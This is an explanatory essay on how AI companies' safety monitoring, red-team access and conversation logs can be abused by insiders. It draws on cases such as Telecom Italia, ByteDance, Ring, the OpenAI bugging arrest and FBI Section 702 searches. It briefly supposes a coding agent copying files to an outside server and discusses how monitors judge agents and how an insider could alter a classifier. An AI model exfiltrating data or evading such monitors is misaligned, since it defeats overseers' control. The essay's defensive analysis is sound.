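The tools Williams sold may have spread much further. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, reported that Trenchant had probably built at least part of Coruna, a set of iPhone hacking tools. Russian government spies used Coruna against a limited number of Ukrainians, and Chinese criminals later used it widely to steal money. The link to Trenchant depends on the accounts of two anonymous former employees. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) mentions speculation that the tools leaked through Williams's sales, but nobody has proved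 it.

Victims like these have no relationship with the company that lost the tools. An AI company could write to a user whose chats an employee had read, but it could not know whom to warn if a stranger used a stolen attack to get help with a fraud. The person defrauded would have no reason to suspect the company's staff.

Exempt accounts cause a different problem, because misuse looks the same as testing. Suppose a red-teamer's account sends 5,000 harmful requests a day, and five of them are for the red-teamer's own use. A reviewer who checks 100 at random has about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the five. Even if the reviewer sees one, such as a request for help breaking into a company's network, it will look like all the others.

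A company can make this much easier to detect by asking testers to register what they plan to test and matching their requests to the plan. It can also record the activity of accounts that are exempt from blocking. A careful insider could still register a test designed to produce the answer they want. Requiring tests to use invented companies and people wherever possible would give the company a better chance of noticing a request that names a real target.

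### The cost of locking tools away

Giving fewer people access reduces the chance of theft. If each person with access had a 0.5 percent chance of abusing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one abuse that year would be about 63 percent with 200 people and under 10 percent with 20.

But the other 180 people presumably had access for a reason. Engineers need the reports to fix weaknesses, and the people who train classifiers need real attacks as examples. If a weakness stays open for an extra month because few people are allowed to know about it, criminals have another month to find it themselves. Such delays are becoming more harmful. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the signatories of an August 2026 letter on cyber defence expected attackers to use AI in more numerous and more complicated attacks within months. They also argued that AI was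 giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

In December 2026, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a related argument about the cryptography findings. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, secrecy mostly delays others from making the same discoveries, and it is useful only if somebody uses the delay to repair what is broken.

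Strict rules are hardest on outside testers, especially small teams. A large firm can send staff to a secure room for a month, but two academics with teaching duties may have to decline, even though they might try something no employee had thought of.

It therefore seems wrong to restrict access to everything equally. A model without refusals deserves the tightest protection because the company can't recall a copy, and testers can usually do their work without one by sending requests to the model on the company's servers. Reports need protection mainly until engineers fix the weaknesses they describe. The company could share attack prompts that no longer work with many more researchers, after checking that they don't work on other companies' models either.

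### How AI companies choose and watch testers

AI companies vet both organisations and individuals. Anthropic itself picked the first users of Mythos Preview and now takes applications, while OpenAI refers to trusted testers. OpenAI's programme for embedded outside assessors has the most detailed public rules. Its cooling-off periods can delay a tester's move to a rival but can't remove the tester's knowledge of attacks.

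Much less information seems to be public about how companies monitor testers after letting them in. The Mythos Preview breach is discouraging, since the group reportedly kept using the model for some time after its release. Anthropic may have carefully vetted every organisation on its list, and its contractor may have passed a background check, but neither precaution would have revealed that other people were using the model. To find that out, Anthropic would have had to compare the people sending requests with the people it had approved.

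## Turning monitoring on employees, critics and journalists

The executive who sold Trenchant's exploits and the engineer who spied on teenagers at Google both acted against their employers. Sometimes the employer orders the misuse, or tolerates it because the result is convenient. The usual controls work badly in those cases, since the managers who read the access records may be the ones who asked for the search.

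There appears to be no public case of an AI company turning its safety monitoring on staff, critics or journalists. Telecom Italia did something similar with data from its phone network, and ByteDance with data from its video app. OpenAI, which has had unusually good reasons to worry about its own staff, reportedly searches their messages to trace leaks.

### Why monitoring an agent also records its user

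A company that monitors its AI agents also has to record what its employees ask them to do, because most misbehaviour by an agent is a departure from what somebody wanted. Suppose an engineer's coding agent copies a folder of test results to a server outside the company. This is alarming if the engineer asked only for a summary of the results, but if the engineer asked for the copy, what matters is whether the engineer had permission. A monitor can't tell these cases apart without reading the engineer's instructions.

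Logs of long sessions also include the engineer's files and messages, and the time of each step shows when the engineer was at work. After a few months, the company could have a fairly complete account of what the engineer works on, whom they ask for help and how often they make mistakes.

OpenAI evidently keeps some records of its employees' prompts. In the criminal case against its former engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, court documents quote a question he allegedly typed into an internal OpenAI assistant nearly two months before his arrest. The assistant was a productivity tool, not a safety monitor, but the company could apparently still link a prompt to a named employee weeks later.

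The misuses that follow are inferred from how such monitoring works. Suppose a safety researcher thinks her managers skipped a test before a release. She asks an agent to collect the test records so that she can report the managers to a regulator, and the agent opens dozens of sensitive files unrelated to her current project. A monitor built to catch agents stealing data should flag that session to a security team. The head of that team may report to the managers she suspects, who could then learn about her complaint before she makes it. The abuse begins only if the managers act on what they have learned.

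A manager who already wants to fire someone could search the monitoring records for a pretext. Suppose an employee runs 20 agent sessions a day, and one session in 2,000 breaks some company rule, for example by opening a file without a good reason. Over 125 working days, or about six months, the chance of at least one breach is about 71 percent. The manager would therefore probably find grounds to discipline any given employee, and could truthfully cite the breach in the dismissal letter.

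An insider would need even less information to use monitoring for office politics. A team leader competing for a budget might ask how often a rival team's agents fail and call it a reliability study.

The possibility of such misuse could also make the monitoring less effective. If staff think managers read their sessions for reasons other than safety, some will move sensitive work to personal chatbot accounts, where the company cannot see what the employee or the model is doing. A lab that wants to catch dangerous behaviour by its agents therefore has a selfish reason to limit other uses of the records.

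### Telecom Italia's dossiers

In 2006, prosecutors in Milan exposed a spying operation run from the security department of Telecom Italia, Italy's biggest phone company. The department had worked with private investigators to compile illegal dossiers on thousands of people, including businesspeople, journalists and employees. Police arrested Giuliano Tavaroli, the company's former security chief, who later accepted a plea deal.

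One target was Christian Vieri, a football striker for Inter Milan, who believed his club had arranged to have him watched. In 2012 a Milan court ordered Inter and Telecom Italia to pay him damages. His case shows how a company can use its ability to look people up to do favours for its friends.

Italian press accounts of the investigation described an anti-fraud system called Radar at the company's mobile phone business. Security staff could reportedly use it to see whom a customer had called without leaving a trace. This allegation comes mainly from accounts of the investigation, not from a published technical examination. A narrower claim is more plausible, namely that Radar searches did not appear in the records the company normally used to check access to call data. Searches can still leave traces elsewhere, such as in the finished dossiers and the memories of the staff who ran them.

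A system with this weakness could have been built for a legitimate reason. An investigator looking into a corrupt colleague does not want that colleague to see the searches, so leaving them out of the ordinary log seems sensible. AI companies have the same reason to hide some of their investigations from the engineers who administer the logs. It is safer to record the searches somewhere the suspect can't look, because leaving no record would also protect a dishonest investigator.

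### ByteDance's search for journalists' sources

In June 2022, BuzzFeed News reported on leaked audio from more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, which indicated that employees in China had repeatedly accessed data about American users. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, wanted to know who was talking to reporters.

Members of ByteDance's internal audit team obtained the IP addresses of several journalists who used TikTok. An IP address often gives a rough location, so the team compared these addresses with those of employees to see whether a reporter and a suspected source had been in the same place. They also took data about some people connected to the reporters.

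Matching IP addresses is simple, but it can easily give the wrong answer. If a reporter and an employee used the same café's wifi within an hour of each other, they may have met there, or they may just work in the same neighbourhood. Mobile networks also often give many customers the same address. ByteDance's team used this method and did not find the leakers.

Forbes reported in October 2022 that ByteDance's audit team had planned to monitor the locations of specific Americans. TikTok publicly denied that anyone had ever used the app to target journalists. Two months later, after an investigation by an outside law firm, ByteDance admitted that its employees had done so. It fired its chief internal auditor, and the executive in China he reported to resigned. ByteDance also said it had removed the audit department's access to American users' data.

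A company would normally ask its internal audit team, among others, to investigate snooping, so the misuse came from people who should have been looking for it. According to Forbes, ByteDance staff in China had also approved the project. Requiring a second person's approval would therefore not have helped much unless that person had been free to refuse.

Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times was one of the reporters whose data ByteDance staff obtained, even though she ran her TikTok account under her cat's name.

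ByteDance compared IP addresses using an app's ordinary account data, not safety monitoring. An AI company could do the same, but it would also have the text of the conversations. If a reporter pasted a leaked memo into a chatbot and asked for a summary, a search for a sentence from the memo would lead to the reporter's account. The same search might also find the source, if they had used a personal account to have the chatbot remove identifying details before leaking the memo.

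Written policies might not clearly forbid a company from searching users' chats to find the source of a leak. OpenAI's policies, for example, allow authorised staff to read consumer chats for security investigations, and a company could describe a leak as a security matter. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this.

### How OpenAI reportedly traces leaks

OpenAI reportedly uses employees' records to search for leaks. In February 2026, Palazzolo reported in *Source*, an article for The Information, that OpenAI's security staff used a custom version of ChatGPT to find out who had talked to the press. The article relied on one person familiar with the matter.

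According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI staff give the model the text of a news story about the company. The model can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether this has ever identified anyone, and OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the account.

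Most companies investigate leaks, and OpenAI may have used the tool only for serious ones. But AI reduces the work involved. Without such a tool, an investigator would need weeks to compare one article with a year of messages, so a company would rarely bother. With it, the company could check every unflattering story on the day it appeared.

The results could also seem more certain than they are. Suppose a story draws on one document that 400 employees could open, and one of them talked to the reporter. The model scans everyone's messages and flags ten suspects. Even if its list includes the leaker 80 percent of the time, each suspect has on average only an 8 percent chance of being the leaker, and at least nine of the ten are innocent. The list would also miss someone who never opened the document but heard about it from a colleague.

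An investigation can go badly wrong at this stage. At Trenchant, the thief oversaw the person conducting the inquiry, and the company fired one of the thief's subordinates. A list of ten names that included his own would have let him blame any of the other nine people.

If only 12 people had been able to open the document, each would have had an 8 percent chance of being the leaker before anyone read any messages. In this example, restricting access to the document narrows the search as much as reading 400 people's messages does, and it also makes a leak less likely.

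### OpenAI's reasons to worry about insiders

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, suggests that restricting documents would be a large change at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

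The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it a little, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything, but AI agents can now search it quickly. The five people also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, although the company and one of the sources said it had since restricted access to sensitive work.

OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to one of the sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure.

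Neither Reuters' sources nor OpenAI described access to users' conversation logs, so the report does not show that employees could read them. But it does suggest that a dishonest employee could have learned a lot without breaking into anything. OpenAI had already fired one employee over prediction-market bets.

### The hidden recorder

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in a conference room used by executives. He has pleaded not guilty.

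According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recording device on about 30 September, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The document also alleges that Alfozan, the Saudi national who was arrested, had no authority to use the room, but that camera footage showed him near it on several dates before the discovery.

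According to court documents cited in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI and the FBI gathered more evidence. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, but OpenAI had no camera inside the room when the device was installed. By 5 October it had one, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. That day, security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board of the same make.

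About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. According to a court filing cited by Reuters, he also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

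These queries are strong evidence for keeping records of what staff ask AI tools, because they may help a jury decide whether the recorder was part of a plan. They are weaker evidence for scanning staff conversations automatically, because nothing public indicates that the queries raised an alarm before someone found the recorder. OpenAI had not answered Gioino's question about this when the article appeared.

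A scanner would have had difficulty flagging these queries anyway. People search every day for a room that holds six. Questions about official visits to Saudi Arabia are less common, but plenty of people might ask them while preparing for a trip. A system that treated them as more suspicious when a Saudi employee asked would put innocent people under suspicion because of their nationality.

In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They said dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, many involving possible trade secrets. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly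 affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that the former OpenAI engineer was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Even if prosecutors never learn why he wanted the recordings, the recordings would support the only charge, one count of secretly intercepting conversations. OpenAI has found no proof that he took source code or customer data, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026).

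His links with Saudi Arabia are also disputed. In October, Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail after prosecutors said he had been days from leaving for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers said he had bought the one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a stay during his paternity leave (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

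On 24 November, Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He is to pay half of the bond, and three old friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, and he faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

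If the allegations are true, OpenAI was right to investigate Alfozan and to keep the investigation secret from him at first. Its known steps were fairly narrow. It needed to explain a physical device and had one room to watch, and the case was before a judge within two weeks of the discovery. His lawyers can now challenge the evidence, whereas an employee accused in a private leak hunt may never see the evidence against them.

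### The three researchers who lost their jobs

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. Its investigation also found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

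The public facts fit two accounts. The researchers may have sent out material that could have hurt the company or its users, in which case almost any employer would have dismissed them. Or OpenAI may have enforced a rule more strictly against critics than against other staff. The timing of their posts is only weak evidence for the second account, because safety researchers often post about safety.

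By 3 October, OpenAI had not disclosed what the information was or who received it, and press coverage included no statement from the three researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Details of the alleged leak would help, but it would help more to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI used agent monitoring or the reported leak-tracing tool in its investigation.

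### Telling an investigation from an abuse

Investigators can run the same search for good or bad reasons, so the difference between legitimate use and abuse has to lie in how the company decides to run it and what happens afterwards.

In a proper investigation, someone writes down the purpose before the search begins. The purpose should be specific enough for a reviewer to check, such as "find out who installed the recorder in this room", because a broad one like "protect company information" could justify reading anyone's messages. The purpose also limits whose records the investigators may open and for which dates. If they find something unrelated, such as an employee's plan to join a union, they should leave it alone unless it reveals serious wrongdoing.

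The person who approves the search should have no stake in the result. If a leak embarrassed the chief executive, that rules out the chief executive and probably most people who report to them. An outside lawyer is better, but not fully independent, because the company pays them.

Employees should know in advance what the company records and when it may look. This needn't reveal a particular investigation. OpenAI could have told all its staff that it kept a record of their queries to internal tools without warning Alfozan that it was investigating him. Once secrecy is no longer needed, the company should tell the people it investigated, including those it cleared, since otherwise they couldn't object to a search that went too far.

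US federal law generally lets employers read messages on systems they provide, especially if staff have accepted a monitoring policy. But the Wiretap Act, under which prosecutors charged Alfozan, forbids secretly recording a private conversation that no participant has agreed to record. Federal labour law also bars companies from spying on most non-managers' efforts to organise. California's privacy law requires larger businesses to tell employees what personal information they collect and why, and to use it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate.

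European rules are stricter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data and restricts its reuse for incompatible purposes. A company that recorded agent sessions to catch misbehaving models would therefore need a good argument for searching them to find a journalist's source. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not checked whether the employer had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be.

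Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, but the protection usually depends on whom they tell.

| Law | Who may receive the report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues with power to act | Covers staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, and only catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law itself |
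| California's general whistleblower law | Government bodies, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The employee must reasonably suspect a breach of law |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | Gives immunity for revealing a trade secret to report a suspected crime or other violation, but does not itself prohibit dismissal |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Internal channels, authorities and, in some circumstances, the public | Covers breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 |

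SB 53 also requires the largest AI developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Agent monitoring could remove that anonymity if a researcher used a company agent to write the report, because the session would be recorded under the researcher's name. A company could prevent this by keeping sessions used for such reports out of ordinary monitoring and forbidding anyone to search for whoever wrote them. Similarly, the EU directive generally bars companies from revealing a whistleblower's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to handle the report.

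The EU directive can protect people who go to the press, for example if they first reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. The two California laws in the table list neither journalists nor outside safety organisations as recipients of protected disclosures. If OpenAI's three former researchers did share information with such an organisation, those laws would probably not protect that disclosure, even if the information concerned a real danger. They might have protected a disclosure of the same information to the state attorney general.

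## Limiting who can see what

Suppose a classifier flags a conversation in which a man asks a chatbot how to find out where his ex-wife has moved. A reviewer deciding whether to close his account needs to read that conversation and perhaps a few of his earlier ones, but nothing that any other user wrote. Companies can enforce this limit more or less strictly. Stricter methods prevent more kinds of abuse, but most also slow down honest work.

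### Access by job role

The loosest common method is role-based access, which gives everyone in the same job the same permissions. For example, reviewers can open any conversation, flagged or not, while sales staff can't open any. This is easy to run and keeps most of the company out, but it lets a reviewer read the chats of a neighbour or a film star.

According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, Ring, which sells home security cameras, gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's videos, whether or not they needed it. In the summer of 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women and looked for cameras whose names suggested a bedroom or bathroom. When a colleague reported him, her supervisor first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report seriously only after noticing that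 the man was watching "pretty girls".

The supervisor's first answer was understandable, because permissions were so broad that thousands of views could pass for work. Narrower permissions therefore make abuse easier to recognise as well as harder to commit.

By early 2019, most Ring staff needed a customer's consent to watch a video. The FTC said Ring could not know how many other employees had snooped before then, because the company had not been checking. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, but denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years earlier.

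Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, described a similar problem in a lawsuit against its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving an audit trail. His claim mainly concerned data such as contact details, IP addresses and profile photos, because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Meta said that it had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that his claims were distorted.

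On 23 March 2026, a federal judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so Baig can refile it (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). The judge found that the whistleblower law he relied on did not protect his complaints, partly because they did not relate to internal accounting controls (Law360, *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*). The judge did not decide whether the engineers had the access Baig described.

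### Narrowing access to one conversation

Under least privilege, a reviewer can open only the flagged conversations in their own queue. If a case is hard to judge, the reviewer can request the user's history, and the software opens only that account. A reviewer with a grudge can no longer look up an ex-partner, unless the classifier flags one of the ex-partner's conversations and the queue assigns it to that reviewer. Incident investigators still need wider access, but a company can keep that group small, as Anthropic does for the safety runs of Insights.

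Permissions also pile up over time. At three minutes per conversation, a reviewer gets through about 160 a day, or 36,000 in a year of 225 working days. If the software never withdraws access, by the end of the year the reviewer can reopen any of them. If access expires when a case closes, and cases stay open for a working week, the reviewer can open only about 800 at any time. Expiry stops reviewers from going back months later for a conversation they remember, but it doesn't stop them from taking screenshots while they have access.

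Requiring reviewers to give a reason for opening a record will sometimes make honest staff realise that they don't have a good one. But dishonest staff can still get in by typing "appeal", unless the software checks the reason against something they don't control, such as an open appeal from that account.

Two-person approval stops a reviewer from acting alone, even one with a good cover story. It fails if the two collude or, probably more often, if the approver is bored. Someone who gets 200 requests a day and has a minute for each will soon approve nearly all of them out of habit, so it makes sense to require approval only for rare steps, such as searching by name. The approver may also be asleep when something urgent happens, so companies pair this rule with break-glass access, which bypasses approval.

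The reviewer usually doesn't need to know who the man is. Software can replace his account name with a random code and the names in his messages with labels such as "Person A". When the reviewer clicks "suspend", the software matches the code to the account and suspends it. A reviewer who can't see names can't search for people they know, and may not recognise them in the queue. But a distinctive story can still reveal who someone is, and somebody has to learn the man's name if the company decides to call the police. The company can make revealing the name a separate step that needs approval.

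Short retention protects against everyone, because nobody can read a deleted conversation. If a user chats at a steady rate, deleting chats after 30 days instead of two years reduces what a snoop can find by about 96 percent. But the remaining 4 percent is the most recent, and that may be what someone spying on a former partner most wants to see. Deletion also destroys evidence that the company may need for an appeal or a police request.

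### Shutting out the administrators

All of these limits except deletion are software settings that an administrator can change. A database engineer may also be able to copy conversations without opening the reviewers' tool. Ordinary encryption of stored data mainly protects against someone stealing a disk. It doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the company's own systems hold the keys.

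Confidential computing is meant to keep data from the administrators too. It runs a program in a sealed part of a processor, which encrypts the program's memory so that whoever operates the machine can't read it. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it is running. A user's device can check the attestation before it sends anything.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known system with this aim, though Apple built it around its own chips and operating system. It handles Apple AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone checks the server's attestation against a public log of software releases, which outside researchers can inspect. It then encrypts the request so that only a server running that software can read it. The server deletes the request after answering it.

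Apple left out the remote login tools that engineers normally use to repair servers, and only the types of log entry it has specified in advance can leave the machine. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard for an insider to steer one person's requests to a tampered server.

AI companies have started to build similar systems, mostly for particular features. Meta introduced Private Processing in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, and Google followed that November with Private AI Compute for some features of its Pixel phones. Also in 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a study of confidential inference (running a model in a sealed environment), whose aims included protecting users' data and preventing theft of the company's models. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, protects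 whole conversations this way, and in March 2026 he announced plans to bring its technology to Meta AI. Authorised staff can still read conversations in the ordinary consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, in the cases listed in the companies' policies.

An insider might still get in through the hardware. In October 2025, researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from the sealed environments of current Intel and AMD chips. A technician who works in a guarded data centre might be able to install one without the difficulty an outsider would face.

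Someone can also read a message before the sender's device encrypts it or after the recipient's device decrypts it. A judge made this point in a separate class action over claims that Meta can read WhatsApp messages, according to The National Law Review. The judge dismissed that complaint but let the plaintiffs file a new one. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026) reports that Texas sued over similar claims in May 2026 and that Meta denies it can access people's encrypted messages.

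### Why an unreadable service is harder to monitor

Suppose the man looking for his ex-wife uses a chatbot whose conversations nobody at the company can read. A classifier can still run inside the sealed environment and block his request, but nobody can check its decisions. A woman who needs his address to serve legal papers might be blocked too, and no reviewer could consider her appeal unless she sent in the conversation herself. Engineers would have no real examples of what the classifier missed. A system designed not to distinguish between users also can't detect that 40 accounts are running the same fraud.

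One compromise is to let the sealed environment release only flagged conversations. With the invented figures from earlier, reviewers would receive about 10,090 conversations a day, and staff could not open the other 99.9 percent. That would be a large improvement on most of the methods above. The weakness is that an insider who could change the classifier could make it release conversations about politics. If the company published its software, outsiders could notice the change, but criminals could also study the classifier and practise evading it.

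Apple probably takes little risk by seeing nothing, because a tool that rewrites emails and summarises notifications offers criminals fairly little. Companies with more capable models face a greater risk of misuse, which is probably why Anthropic began storing even business customers' text from its strongest models.

### The FBI's searches of Americans' messages

The best available test of ordinary access controls comes from the FBI. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those Americans send them, without a court order for each target. FBI staff may search their share of this data for an American's name, phone number or email address only if specific facts suggest that the search will find foreign intelligence. An AI company has much the same problem when staff can search a large store of private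 conversations as a legitimate part of their job.

In late 2020 and early 2021, FBI analysts ran more than 278,000 searches that the Department of Justice (DOJ) judged improper, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) gives examples from 2020 and 2021. FBI staff searched for members of Congress, people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

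Many of the improper searches were accidents. The FBI's software searched several databases at once and included the Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some staff didn't know they were searching it. The FBI had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a threat. Other staff misunderstood the rules. Batch searches, which ran many names under one justification, could turn one mistake into thousands of violations.

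In summer 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so users had to choose to include the Section 702 data. It also developed a reminder for users who left the data out, in case they had meant to include it. Lawyers began approving batches of 100 or more searches.

The FBI already required a written reason, but staff could pick one from a menu. The court that oversees the programme doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and in autumn 2021 the FBI made staff explain each search for an American in their own words. At first they wrote the explanation after running the search but before reading the results. From September 2023 they had to write it before searching.

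The table shows how many searches for Americans the FBI reported in each year to the end of November. The 2021 figure comes from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, and the 2022 figure comes from PCLOB, the US government's privacy oversight board for counterterrorism. The rest come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which counts a repeated search term only once.

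| Year | Searches for Americans | Main changes that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Data excluded by default; lawyers approve large batches; staff write their own reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups need approval |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve every batch; staff give the reason before searching |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Every search for an American needs approval, except in emergencies; DOJ reviews all those the FBI identifies |
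| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI begins recording searches through a filtering tool |

The biggest drop in the table is the least informative about whether the controls worked. PCLOB notes that almost all the searches in the first half of 2021 came from a few large batches run by one user, who was looking for possible victims of Russian hacking, so the numbers would have dropped sharply in 2022 even if the FBI had changed nothing. The later drop of about 95 percent, from 119,383 to 5,518, has no such simple explanation, so the controls probably account for more of it. Neither the FBI nor DOJ has systematically studied the causes.

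The rate of violations is better evidence than the number of searches. In the year after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, DOJ reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as concerning Americans and found 127 violations. Of these, 37 broke the main legal standard only because of typing errors, and 18 because the user didn't have enough facts to justify the search. Another 49 lacked a lawyer's approval, and almost half of those came in the new rule's first two months.

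Requiring approval for batch searches seems to have worked particularly well. PCLOB reports that only a few have broken the rules since September 2023, even though staff ran 3,486 in 2025, up from 673 the year before. The inspector general still thought a year was too short to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

### The searches nobody counted

The FBI's figures leave out searches made with a "participants filter" that its main system had included since 2014. After running a search, an analyst could choose a person from a menu and see only that person's communications. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that DOJ found the filter was running new searches of the raw data rather than just sorting results. Analysts could use it without giving a reason or getting approval, and the FBI kept no count of its use. DOJ noticed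 the problem in August 2024. The FBI switched the filter off in February 2025 and later restored it with the usual prompts and records.

PCLOB considers the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) accepted that violations seemed to have fallen but told the Senate that nobody knows how many Americans the FBI searched for with the filter or how often it broke the rules. Her argument is stronger, because an analyst who is allowed to read 10,000 messages learns little about any one American until they can pick out that person's messages with a click.

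A reviewer's tool at an AI company could easily have the same flaw. If it required a reason to open a flagged conversation but offered a menu of the user's other chats, or of accounts that share an IP address, the reviewer could search without the software treating it as a search. This is a guess about how such tools might work and does not describe any company's actual tool.

The FBI's problem may not be over. On 17 March 2026, the court renewed its approval of the programme in an opinion that is still secret. The American Prospect (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the judge objected to tools that agencies had built for processing messages. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relies on press reports, the FBI had been using another filter like the first one, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If so, the figures for 2025 are also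 incomplete. The Brennan Center, where Goitein works, supports requiring the FBI to get a warrant for such searches.

Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that the opinion describes serious abuses that affect Americans' rights. The administration is appealing the ruling, according to a speech in the Congressional Record. By late September it had missed a legal deadline to declassify the opinion (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*), and on 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it. Section 702 expired in June after Congress failed to act (CBS News, 2026, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*), but the court's order lets the surveillance continue until March 2027.

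Searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups also rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told PCLOB that the likely reasons were operational need and staff's growing familiarity with the rules. The deputy director must approve searches about politicians and journalists. That should stop a curious analyst, but it would not stop the leadership if it wanted to search for its own critics.

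### When waiting is dangerous

Some FBI and DOJ staff worry that the new rules prevent searches that the FBI ought to run. PCLOB lists possible reasons, including long forms, constant audits and fear of punishment for a simple mistake. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some staff now read through the data by hand to avoid running a search, which would be slower and worse for privacy.

AI companies fear that a reviewer will be waiting for permission while a user prepares to hurt someone. The killings at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, made this fear much more vivid. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account,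 and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to cause serious harm. It contacted the police after the attack.

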